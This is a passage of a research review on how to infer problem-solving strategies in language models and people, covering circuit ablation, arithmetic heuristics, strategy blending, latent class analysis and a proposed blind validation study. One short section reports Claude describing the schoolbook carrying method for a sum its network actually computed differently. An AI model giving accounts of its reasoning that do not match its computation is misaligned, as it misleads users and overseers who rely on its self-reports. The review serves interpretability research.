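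A researcher could instead follow the logic of the mental rotation experiments and vary one feature of the problem, such as the number of steps, to look for strategies. If one language model writes more for each extra step and another always writes the same amount, that would suggest they use different procedures. Training also affects how wordy a language model is, so the change in length as steps are added would be more informative than the average length. Even then, the written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer.

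### Testing one language model many times

Researchers can ask a language model the same question a hundred times without it remembering earlier attempts, which they can't do with people. Kuang and colleagues collected ten answers per question and averaged them to get more reliable scores. Repeated answers could also show how hard each question is for one language model. If researchers always score the most probable option, repeating the question adds no information, so they have to vary the wording, names or numbers instead.

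The researcher can also write as many new items as needed. With 200 items of one type and 200 of another, the standard error of each success rate is at most 3.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether a language model does better on the first type, without comparing it with a thousand related models. This avoids inferring individual processes from differences between people, which Molenaar warned about. Researchers would still have to rule out that the model switches between strategies, since a mixture of two success rates can look like a single one.

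New items can also remove the effect of the answer key. In Web of Lies, changing one statement can turn a "Yes" problem into a "No" problem. If language models got credit only for solving both versions, BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma would presumably score zero. If calme's errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would solve both in about 84 percent of pairs at its current success rates.

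## Several mechanisms for one task inside language models

Researchers can switch off part of any language model whose weights are public and see which answers change, which psychologists can't do with a test-taker's reasoning. This lets researchers study the model's mechanism, the computation that produces an answer, directly instead of inferring it from scores.

### Switching parts off

Most language models are transformers, networks made of stacked layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from one word of the text to another, and a block of neurons, which processes the information at each word separately. Every component adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input.

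Researchers use ablation to find out which components matter for a task. They replace a component's output with zero, with its average over many prompts, or with its output on a different prompt, and check how the answer changes. Removing almost any component hurts performance somewhat. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare the drop from removing the components under study with the drop from removing an equal number of randomly chosen components of the same kinds.

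A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is claimed to carry out one task. In a standard test task, the network has to complete a sentence like "When Ana and Ben went to the park, Ben gave a ball to" with "Ana". To test a circuit for this task, researchers ablate everything outside it and calculate its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − baseline) / (whole network's score − baseline)

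The score usually measures how strongly the network favors the right answer over a particular wrong one, and the baseline is the score with everything ablated. If the whole network scores 4, the baseline is 0, and the circuit scores 3.4, then the circuit's faithfulness is 3.4/4, or 0.85. Researchers usually look for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of about 0.8.

A faithful circuit is not necessarily the right account of a mechanism. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two faithful circuits for the same task that shared only 4 percent of their connections. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found circuits that reproduced nearly all of a network's correct answers but fewer than half of its errors.

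Automated methods estimate how much each connection contributes to the answer for each prompt, average the estimates across prompts, and keep the connections with the highest averages. Averaging in this way assumes that the network handles every prompt in the same way. Earlier researchers made the same assumption when they averaged children's addition times, and the averages hid most of the children's strategies.

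### One circuit for two mechanisms

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when the assumption is false. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and looked for a single circuit in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on box questions |
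|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box questions only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each of the first two circuits fails on the other's task, so the tasks rely on different mechanisms. The circuit found with the mixed prompts was faithful to both tasks, but it combined the two separate circuits, since 98 percent of its connections came from at least one of them. Researchers can't tell from a circuit's faithfulness how many mechanisms it contains, much as Mislevy and Verhelst couldn't tell from a good overall fit that one person in six was guessing.

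Rai and colleagues then looked for different mechanisms within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant was faithful on another. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three language models. In 43 pairs, each circuit was faithful on the other variant, in 86 only one was, and in 7 neither was.

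Circuits often failed to transfer, but a failure in one direction is weak evidence of a different mechanism. In one pair, the circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the circuit for two numbers failed on three. The network may have added three numbers by the same procedure with an extra step. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence, but they came from only two tasks, the sentences about Ana and Ben and the box questions. Even in those pairs, the two circuits typically shared 45 percent of their combined connections.

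### Grouping questions by mechanism

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. For each prompt, they list the connections that account for 99 percent of the estimated contributions to the answer. They then use a standard clustering program to group prompts with similar lists, and look for a separate circuit in each group.

Latent class analysis groups many respondents by their answers, whereas this method groups the questions given to one network by what happened inside the network as it answered them. Siegler and Wilson also sorted items, but they relied on a theory of how people would solve them. This method needs no such theory. It can also find groups when the network gets every question right, which latent class analysis could not do because all the scores would be the same.

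It has some of the same weaknesses, though. The clustering program produces groups whether or not the network uses several mechanisms, and someone has to choose how many. An automatic criterion split the single-task data into too many groups, so Rai and colleagues set the number to match the variants they had written. The program also assigns each prompt to a single group, without a posterior probability to show how uncertain the assignment is.

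To measure how much structure their grouping method found, Rai and colleagues compared it with splitting the prompts at random. When they mixed two different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. The method also mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs whose circuits failed in both directions. In four of these pairs, the resulting circuits clearly specialized in different variants, compared with two pairs for random splits. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than chance.

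The groups could also reflect differences in the prompts' wording. The network may use different connections to read prompts with different grammar, even if it then finds the answer in the same way. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right.

### Many small rules for one sum

In arithmetic, several mechanisms can also contribute to the same answer. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models solve problems such as 226 − 68. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it found a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96, in which about 200 neurons in each of the later layers did most of the computation. The neurons each responded to a simple pattern and did not carry out anything like column subtraction. One, for example, responded to subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180. Many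 of the neurons raised the probability of every answer that fitted their pattern.

A simplified example shows how such rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose one neuron boosts all answers from 150 to 180, another boosts those ending in 8, and a third boosts those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Many numbers fit each rule, but only 158 fits all three, so it gets the largest total boost.

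Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule, then disabled one type at a time. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 percent. Most answers remained correct because other rules still supported them.

The DINA model would describe this badly, since it assumes that a correct answer requires every skill the item needs. An additive model, where each rule contributes something, comes closer. Even then, a list of the rules that apply to an item would not be enough, because problems the network got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

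### The same sum in symbols, words and code

How hard an arithmetic problem is also depends on how it is written. The same Llama model got 75 percent of a set of multiplication problems right when they were written as plain symbols, 97 percent as Python code and 65 percent as word problems. A psychologist who saw such differences between people might suspect that they were using different strategies. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether the network uses different neurons for each format.

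They ranked the later-layer neurons by their effect on the answer in each format and selected those that ranked near the top in all three. For addition and subtraction, 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per layer were enough to restore nearly full performance when the other later-layer neurons were ablated. Ablating only the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

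Naganna and colleagues next took problems that the network solved when they were written as code or as word problems but got wrong when they were written in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of addition and subtraction errors and 80 to 85 percent of multiplication errors, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They concluded that most failures come from a shared circuit being in the wrong state, not from a separate circuit for each format.

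The experiment supports a shared final stage, but it is weaker evidence that the whole procedure is shared. These neurons raise the probability of particular answers, so copying their activity from a successful run may amount to copying the answer. The researchers also left intact the attention heads and the first 16 layers, where the network reads the problem. The network could still reach the shared stage differently in each format.

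The neurons' roles also varied more across formats than their importance did. Naganna and colleagues classified the shared neurons by the rule types from the 2024 study. On average, only 31 percent had exactly the same types in all three formats, although the lists of types overlapped much more than expected by chance.

### Equal scores in three language models

These studies compare questions within one language model. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, three language models that each use about a billion parameters per word. Pythia was trained on different data from the other two, and OLMoE alone uses just part of its network for each word.

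One task was to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. All three language models got 99.6 percent of 500 prompts right. In each model, Xu ablated the five attention heads that attended most to the last two digits of the starting year and, separately, the heads that attended mainly to the previous word.

| | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
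| Accuracy before ablation | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Points lost without the starting-year heads | 69 | 1 | 5 |
| Points lost without the previous-word heads | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Ablating random heads in the same layers as the starting-year heads had no effect. This comes close to showing different mechanisms behind equal scores. No item response model could have found the difference, because the language models each made only two errors in 500 prompts, which left almost no pattern of right and wrong answers to analyze.

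However, the table shows which heads each network depends on, not the steps it follows. Two networks could follow the same steps but have different amounts of backup for ablated heads. In OLMo, ablating the starting-year heads barely reduced accuracy but cut the network's preference for valid years by about 40 percent, so those heads did contribute. Xu ablated only attention heads, and much of the comparison between years may happen in the neurons.

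Language models can differ greatly in how much they depend on one type of head for the same task. On the sentences about Ana and Ben, ablating the previous-word heads lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 points and raised OLMoE's by 26. Xu reports that, across four tasks, no two of the 12 combinations of task and language model depended mainly on the same type of head to a similar degree. That seems too strong, because on a task about which person lives in which city, ablating the previous-word heads lowered accuracy more than ablating any other type in both OLMo (32 points) and OLMoE (38 points).

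Attention heads that seem suited to a task can lower a model's accuracy on it. In the task about people and cities, Xu ablated five heads in Pythia that attended to the relevant city, and accuracy rose from 49 to 86 percent. A network with a working mechanism can therefore still score low because of interference.

### Memorizing and generalizing at once

Researchers can study competing strategies more precisely in small transformers that they train themselves. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained such networks to predict the color of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the earlier draws. Each training sequence came from one of a fixed set of urns with different mixes of colored balls.

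Two strategies work well. A memorizing network infers which training urn the balls probably came from and predicts from that urn's contents. A generalizing network predicts from the counts of the colors drawn so far, which also works for urns that were not in the training data.

Suppose there were two training urns, one with 80 percent red balls and one with 20 percent, and the draws so far are three reds and a blue. The first urn is now 94 percent likely, so memorizing gives a 0.76 probability that the next ball is red. Generalizing gives 0.67, from counting one extra ball of each color to allow for the small sample. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the network's prediction as a weighted average:

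P(next ball) = w × P(next ball by memorizing) + (1 − w) × P(next ball by generalizing)

If w is 0.7, the probability of red is 0.74, which neither strategy would give by itself.

The weight depends on two opposing terms. Memorizing fits the training data better, and this advantage grows with training. But memorizing more urns requires a more complex solution, and the theory assumes that networks tend to learn simple ones. With a moderate number of urns, a network therefore generalizes at first and memorizes later. More urns delay the switch to memorizing, and larger networks memorize more readily.

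With only three adjustable numbers for each type of task, the formula closely predicted the networks' outputs across many training runs. On linear regression problems, it explained 97 percent of the variance on average. Much of this success probably comes from conditions where one strategy dominates, which provide little evidence about how the networks blend strategies. Wurgaft and colleagues also examined only the networks' outputs, so their results don't show that the networks contain two separate mechanisms.

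In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined the internals of two-layer transformers. They trained the networks on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before, according to one of a fixed number of rule tables. The networks went through up to four strategies, which differed in whether they memorized or generalized and whether they used single symbols or pairs. Each strategy had its own circuit.

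The network generalizes from pairs by finding earlier occurrences of the current symbol and checking what followed them. It memorizes by combining evidence from the whole sequence into a summary of which table is in use, then retrieving that table's predictions. Gibson and colleagues tested the memorizing mechanism by taking the summary from a sequence made with one table and inserting it while the network processed a sequence made with another. The network then predicted according to the first table.

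With fewer than about 94 tables, the networks went on to memorize, and with more tables they first learned to generalize from pairs. Gibson and colleagues explain the threshold with the same kind of weighted average. Whichever circuit predicts better early in training gets more weight, and a circuit with more weight learns faster, so a small lead grows. When the researchers slowed the generalizing circuit's learning, the threshold roughly doubled, as this explanation predicts.

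Sixty-four networks trained near the threshold had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values. Some learned to generalize from pairs early and others never did, with few in between. An analyst who tested these networks would find two real classes among them.

### Blending and strategy classes

A mixture item response model assumes that each person uses one strategy, and its posterior probabilities express the analyst's uncertainty about which strategy that is. The weight w instead describes how much each strategy contributes to the network's prediction.

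The formula for blending looks the same as Galyardt's for a child who counts on some problems and retrieves the answer on others. In the urn example, a network that memorized on 70 percent of occasions and generalized on the rest would also predict red with an overall probability of 0.74. Researchers can tell the two kinds of network apart only because they can read a network's probabilities before it gives an answer. A network that switched between strategies would give red a probability of 0.76 on some occasions and 0.67 on others, while one that blended them would give 0.74 every time.

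Blending can also change which answers are right. Suppose a question has three options, C is correct, and two strategies give these probabilities.

| Option | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If evaluators take the most probable option as the answer, only a network that blends the two strategies gets the question right. A mixture model with one class for each strategy would predict that no network can solve it. The analyst would have to add a third class to fit the data, and might mistake it for a third strategy. If the network instead sampled its answer from the probabilities, it would be right 40 percent of the time with either strategy or the blend.

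Whether strategy classes make sense for language models therefore depends on how the weights vary. If most language models have weights near 0 or 1, like Gibson and colleagues' 64 networks, classes describe them well. If the weights are spread evenly, a mixture model will divide a continuous range at arbitrary points. The circuits that failed to transfer between variants suggest that the weights may also vary from one question to the next. In that case, no single class would fit a language model on the whole test.

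Nobody has measured such weights for large language models on ordinary benchmarks. It would be hard to do because researchers can't list the strategies for most benchmark questions, let alone calculate exactly what each one predicts, as they can in the urn problem. An analyst could still label each language model by its dominant strategy, but a model with a weight of 0.55 on that strategy would get the same label as one with a weight of 0.95.

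## Checking inferred strategy classes against independent evidence of process

A model that sorts test-takers into strategy classes can fit their answers well and still be wrong about how they solved the problems. To check a class, a researcher needs evidence, not used to form the class, of how its members solved the problems. Geiser and Janssen's comparison of two mental rotation tests lacked such evidence, because they inferred the strategies on both tests from right and wrong answers.

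The evidence also has to reflect strategy rather than ability, because any measure of ability can agree with the inferred classes even if they don't correspond to strategies. It should come from the same answers the model classified, since a child who counts on one day may retrieve the answer from memory on the next.

### Verbal reports and brain imaging

The simplest check is to ask people what they did. *Early Engagement of Parietal Cortex for Subtraction Solving Predicts Longitudinal Gains* reviews the objections to this. People may calculate so automatically that they don't notice, and then report that they remembered the answer. Being asked may also push them towards the strategy they think the researcher expects.

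People's reports of how they solve arithmetic problems are informative. In *Dissociating Arithmetic Operations in the Parietal Cortex*, adults solved simple multiplication and subtraction problems in a brain scanner and reported on a questionnaire in another session how they solved each one. They took 1.98 seconds on average for problems where they reported retrieving the answer and 2.26 seconds where they reported calculating it. Error rates did not differ significantly, so accuracy would have been little help in telling the strategies apart.

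That gap supports the reports on average, but not for single answers. If times in both groups are normally distributed with the standard deviation the study gives (0.39 seconds), sorting answers by a cutoff halfway between the averages would match the questionnaire on only 64 percent of answers, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

Tschentscher and Hauk (2015), in *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects*, found that self-reported strategies predicted performance in addition and multiplication better than objective features such as the size of the numbers. But in any such study, people may judge their strategy by how long the problem seemed to take. Reports and response times would then agree even if the reports were wrong about the method.

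*Early Engagement* used brain imaging, which doesn't depend on people's impressions, to test whether children become fluent at subtraction by memorizing answers or by calculating faster. Gains in fluency should go with activity in verbal regions of the brain if children memorize answers, and with activity in regions that handle quantities if they calculate faster. Early activity in the parietal cortex, which includes quantity regions, predicted later gains. This fits faster calculation better, but a brain region can do several jobs, and a result about gains across children doesn't show how one child solved one problem.

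*Unraveling latent cognitive, metacognitive, strategic, and affective processes underlying children's problem-solving* (2025) comes closer to checking inferred strategies. Children in a scanner judged whether sums such as 3 + 4 = 7 were correct. The researchers used a cognitive model to infer the children's strategies, then compared these with the strategies the children reported in a separate session. The reports were independent of the model, but they were about a different session, and children may check an answer differently from how they would work one out.

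### Language models' accounts of their own arithmetic

Asking a language model how it got an answer is even less reliable. In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum at about 92, while another used the 6 and the 9 to compute the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When asked for its method, Claude described the one taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens.

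One likely reason is that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, and learned separately how to do them. Asking Claude afterwards how it did a sum can't have changed the computation, as it might with a person, but its reply need not draw on that computation.

Researchers also disagree about what language models compute when they add. Nikankin and colleagues described a "bag of heuristics". *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate groups of neurons that each produce one digit of the result, and presented this as evidence of a more structured process. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized models place numbers on a helix and add them much as one adds the angles of clock hands. On a dial with ten marks, for example, moving 9 marks on from 6 ends at 5, the last digit of 6 + 9.

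These accounts may describe different networks or different parts of the same process. A description of the process as digit-by-digit addition would be partly right under one account and mostly wrong under the others. A researcher who wants to check a language model's report, or a strategy class, against its mechanism therefore has to establish the mechanism first.

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, gave language models a student's answers to one personality or mood questionnaire and asked them to predict the student's answers to others. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a simple regression on the network's internal activity predicted 78 of 96 scores better than chance. But Hsu and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the network used that information to produce its answers. To test whether it did, researchers have to change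 the activity and see whether the answers change as predicted.

### Rule-like classes in networks without rules

Psychologists have applied latent class analysis to systems whose workings they knew. In 1989 James McClelland built a small neural network that learned the balance-scale task from examples. According to Schapiro and McClelland, twenty input units represented the number of weights on each side and their distances from the fulcrum. Two hidden units processed the weights and two others the distances, and all four fed into two output units that gave the answer. The training examples included many extra problems with equal distances, so the network learned to rely on weight first. It learned only through slight changes to its connection strengths after each example, and it contained no rules like Siegler's.

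McClelland and a colleague argued that the network nevertheless acquired rules in steps, as children seem to. Jansen and van der Maas tested this in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*. They found that latent class models fitted the answers of 484 pupils but not those of the network, and concluded that rules do not describe what the network does. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar repeated McClelland's simulations in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks* and found no sign of sudden transitions between stages.

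Quinlan and colleagues used latent class analysis to study cascade-correlation networks, which add hidden units as they learn. The analysis found some of the same rules in these networks as in people, although nobody had put rules into them. Until then, the method had seemed able to tell children who used rules from a network that had none. The networks also showed rules that researchers had never seen in people, and they did not master torque, which Quinlan and colleagues took as showing the networks' limits as models of children.

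In *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task*, Shultz and Takane (2007) attributed the strange rules to latent class analysis. They argued that the method tends to produce small, unreliable classes that are hard to interpret, both in studies of people and in simulations, and that researchers should discount these classes. In *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task*, van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen (2007) replied with new simulations in which the method detected small classes reliably. They added that Siegler's way of matching children to rules has no advantage, since it amounts to a very restricted latent class analysis.

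Both sides could be right about their simulations, because a method can reliably find a small class that exists and still produce a spurious one when its assumptions fail. Mixture models produce spurious classes when items differ in discrimination.

The argument over torque led Dandurand and Shultz (2009) to build a neural network system that contains an actual torque rule. *Modeling Acquisition of a Torque Rule on the Balance-scale Task* distinguishes using a rule, which means having it and applying it, from following one, which means behaving as if one had it. The system combined an "intuitive" network that had learned only from examples with a second network that could use a ready-made torque formula. A third network estimated confidence in the intuitive answer, and when confidence was low, the system used the second network instead. The combined system solved over 90 percent of new problems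 that need multiplication.

The system also switched mechanisms from item to item. The intuitive network answered 60 percent of the items on a Siegler-style test but only 9 percent of those that need multiplication. A single strategy label would therefore be wrong for many of the system's answers.

Schapiro and McClelland declined to use latent class analysis because it assumes that there are separate classes. Instead, they added random noise to the 1989 network and let its attention to weight and distance shift during the test. They then gave the network a version of the test that 314 children had taken, in which the distances grew and shrank.

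| Pattern of answers | Children | Original network | Extended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to correct answers and stays | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Switches back at a smaller distance than it switched | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Switches back at the same distance | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

The extended network produced the first two patterns, the supposed signs of sudden change, without any rules. Its scores also bunched where rules would put them. On the five pretest items that counted, a child using Rule I should get one right and a child using Rule II four. Of the children, 77 percent had one of these two scores, and so did 74 percent of the network's test sessions. (The 1,680 sessions came from only 30 networks, tested repeatedly as they learned.)

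Schapiro and McClelland conclude that the change from Rule I to Rule II is usually gradual, though they accept that some children may use explicit rules. Eleven children switched permanently only when the difference in distance reached four or five. The network could represent differences only up to four, and it never switched permanently at four.

Rule-like answers, and even rule-like classes, are therefore weak evidence of explicit rules. The 1997 result doesn't change this, since it shows only that one network failed to produce such classes. Neither side had an analyst sort a mixture of systems with known mechanisms without being told which was which. The dispute was also mostly about answers, although *Interpreting the internal structure of a connectionist model* (Dawson and Zimmerman, 2003) had argued that researchers should analyse what such networks represent internally.

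### A validation study

Researchers could run a blind sorting test on the balance scale fairly easily. They could train 3,000 small networks, each from different random starting values. They would insert the addition rule in 1,200 networks, much as Dandurand and Shultz inserted a torque formula, and Rule II, which puts weight first, in the other 1,800. All the networks would need some random noise, or sorting them would be too easy.

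The researchers then choose items on which the two mechanisms give different answers. Random selection works badly because it can miss these items. Dandurand and Shultz count 200 conflict problems on a balance scale with five weights and five distances, and only 52 of them give different answers under multiplying and adding. Five conflict problems picked at random have a 22 percent chance of including none of the 52.

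In this study, there are 24 problems that only the weight-first networks should get right, such as three weights at distance 2 against one weight at distance 5. There are 84 that only the adding networks should get right, such as three weights at distance 1 against one at distance 4. If both kinds of network slip equally often, each has an expected score of about 20 out of 40 on a test with 20 problems of each type, so any classes the analyst finds are very unlikely to be levels of ability.

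The analyst receives only the table of right and wrong answers, with the networks in random order. Before learning the mechanisms, the analyst decides how many classes there are, names the strategy behind each and records every network's posterior probabilities. Naming the classes in advance prevents the analyst from matching them to the mechanisms in whichever way looks better afterwards.

Other researchers, who don't know the classes, then ablate the inserted function in each network and, for comparison, a random part of the same size. This step checks the records as well as the classes, because a network may have learned to answer without the function it was given. Dandurand and Shultz make the same point about science students, who may not use the torque rule on problems they can solve intuitively.

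The table shows invented results.

| Invented data | Analyst says weight first | Analyst says adding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism is weight first | 1,500 | 300 | 1,800 |
| Mechanism is adding | 150 | 1,050 | 1,200 |
| Total | 1,650 | 1,350 | 3,000 |

The analyst is right about 2,550 networks, or 85 percent. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The analyst labels 55 percent of the networks weight-first, and 60 percent really are, so random labels in these proportions would agree on 0.55 × 0.60 = 33 percent. For adding, the figure is 0.45 × 0.40 = 18 percent, which makes 51 percent in total. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 49 points the analyst achieved:

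kappa = (0.85 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.69

In Mislevy and Verhelst's rotation example, the model also labelled 85 percent of people correctly, but three quarters of them rotated the object, so more of that agreement would be expected by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.55.

Kappa has no natural cutoff for good agreement, because noise limits what anyone could infer from 40 answers. A fairer standard is the kappa of an analyst who knows the true success rates for each mechanism and only has to classify the networks. For the 450 networks where the analyst and the records disagree, the ablations may show which was wrong.

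The study also needs a set of networks with no real classes. The weighted-sum model of Hofman and colleagues provides one, because adding gradually turns into Rule II as weight counts more relative to distance. Researchers could build 3,000 more networks spread evenly between the two. If the analyst confidently reports two strategies in this set too, the good kappa in the first set means much less.

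Later rounds could use more realistic networks, such as the transformer in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024). The researchers trained it to add whole numbers and verified its entire algorithm, including rare cases. The 64 networks that Gibson and colleagues trained near the threshold between memorizing and generalizing would be a harder test, because nobody designed their strategies.

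### Mechanisms that give identical answers

This design can't distinguish mechanisms that give the same answer to every item. If some networks moved the larger pile outwards peg by peg (the "buggy rule") instead of adding, the analyst would put them in the adding class, however many networks were tested. Such a group would be worth including on purpose, to show that one class can contain different mechanisms. A class that passes the test is a group of mechanisms that give similar answers to these items, and new items may split it.

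Evidence other than answers can distinguish some mechanisms that produce the same answers. Schapiro and McClelland note that their kind of network can produce the answers of the addition or buggy rule, but not the response times expected of someone working through either rule. In artificial networks, ablation could also distinguish two such mechanisms if they use different parts of the network.

### How steady are circuits?

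The researchers in the balance-scale study know which function they inserted, but in a large language model they would have to search for the circuit behind each strategy. Li and Subramani found that such circuits are an unstable standard. They studied five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10 percent of the network's parts that seemed to contribute most, then kept the parts selected in at least half the examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, and once with single neurons.

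| | Heads and blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical example's circuit that the task's circuit contains | 89% | 4% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Overlap between the circuits that two search methods find for the same task (1 = identical) | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The circuits of heads and blocks are consistent across examples but not specific to the task. Ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Circuits of single neurons are specific to the task, but few of the neurons recur across examples. The first two rows come from one search method, and a second method showed the same contrast.

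The two methods often assign different parts to a circuit. For heads and blocks, their circuits for the same task overlapped less (0.23) than one method's circuits for two different tasks (0.56). If a strategy class conflicts with one method's circuits, the circuits may be wrong. Researchers should use at least two methods and count a class as contradicted only where the methods give the same result.

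The ablation test also needs to be stricter than checking whether performance falls. Removing the parts behind one strategy should hurt the language models classed as using it more than removing the parts behind the other strategy does. Circuits made of attention heads and blocks of neurons would often fail this test, because much of their content seems to be general-purpose. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 17 parts belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were blocks of neurons.

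Addition is an encouraging exception. When Li and Subramani ablated only the heads and blocks that distinguish the addition circuit from another task's, accuracy fell by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks. Arithmetic may therefore be the best place to try the validation study on large language models, though researchers still disagree about how those models add.
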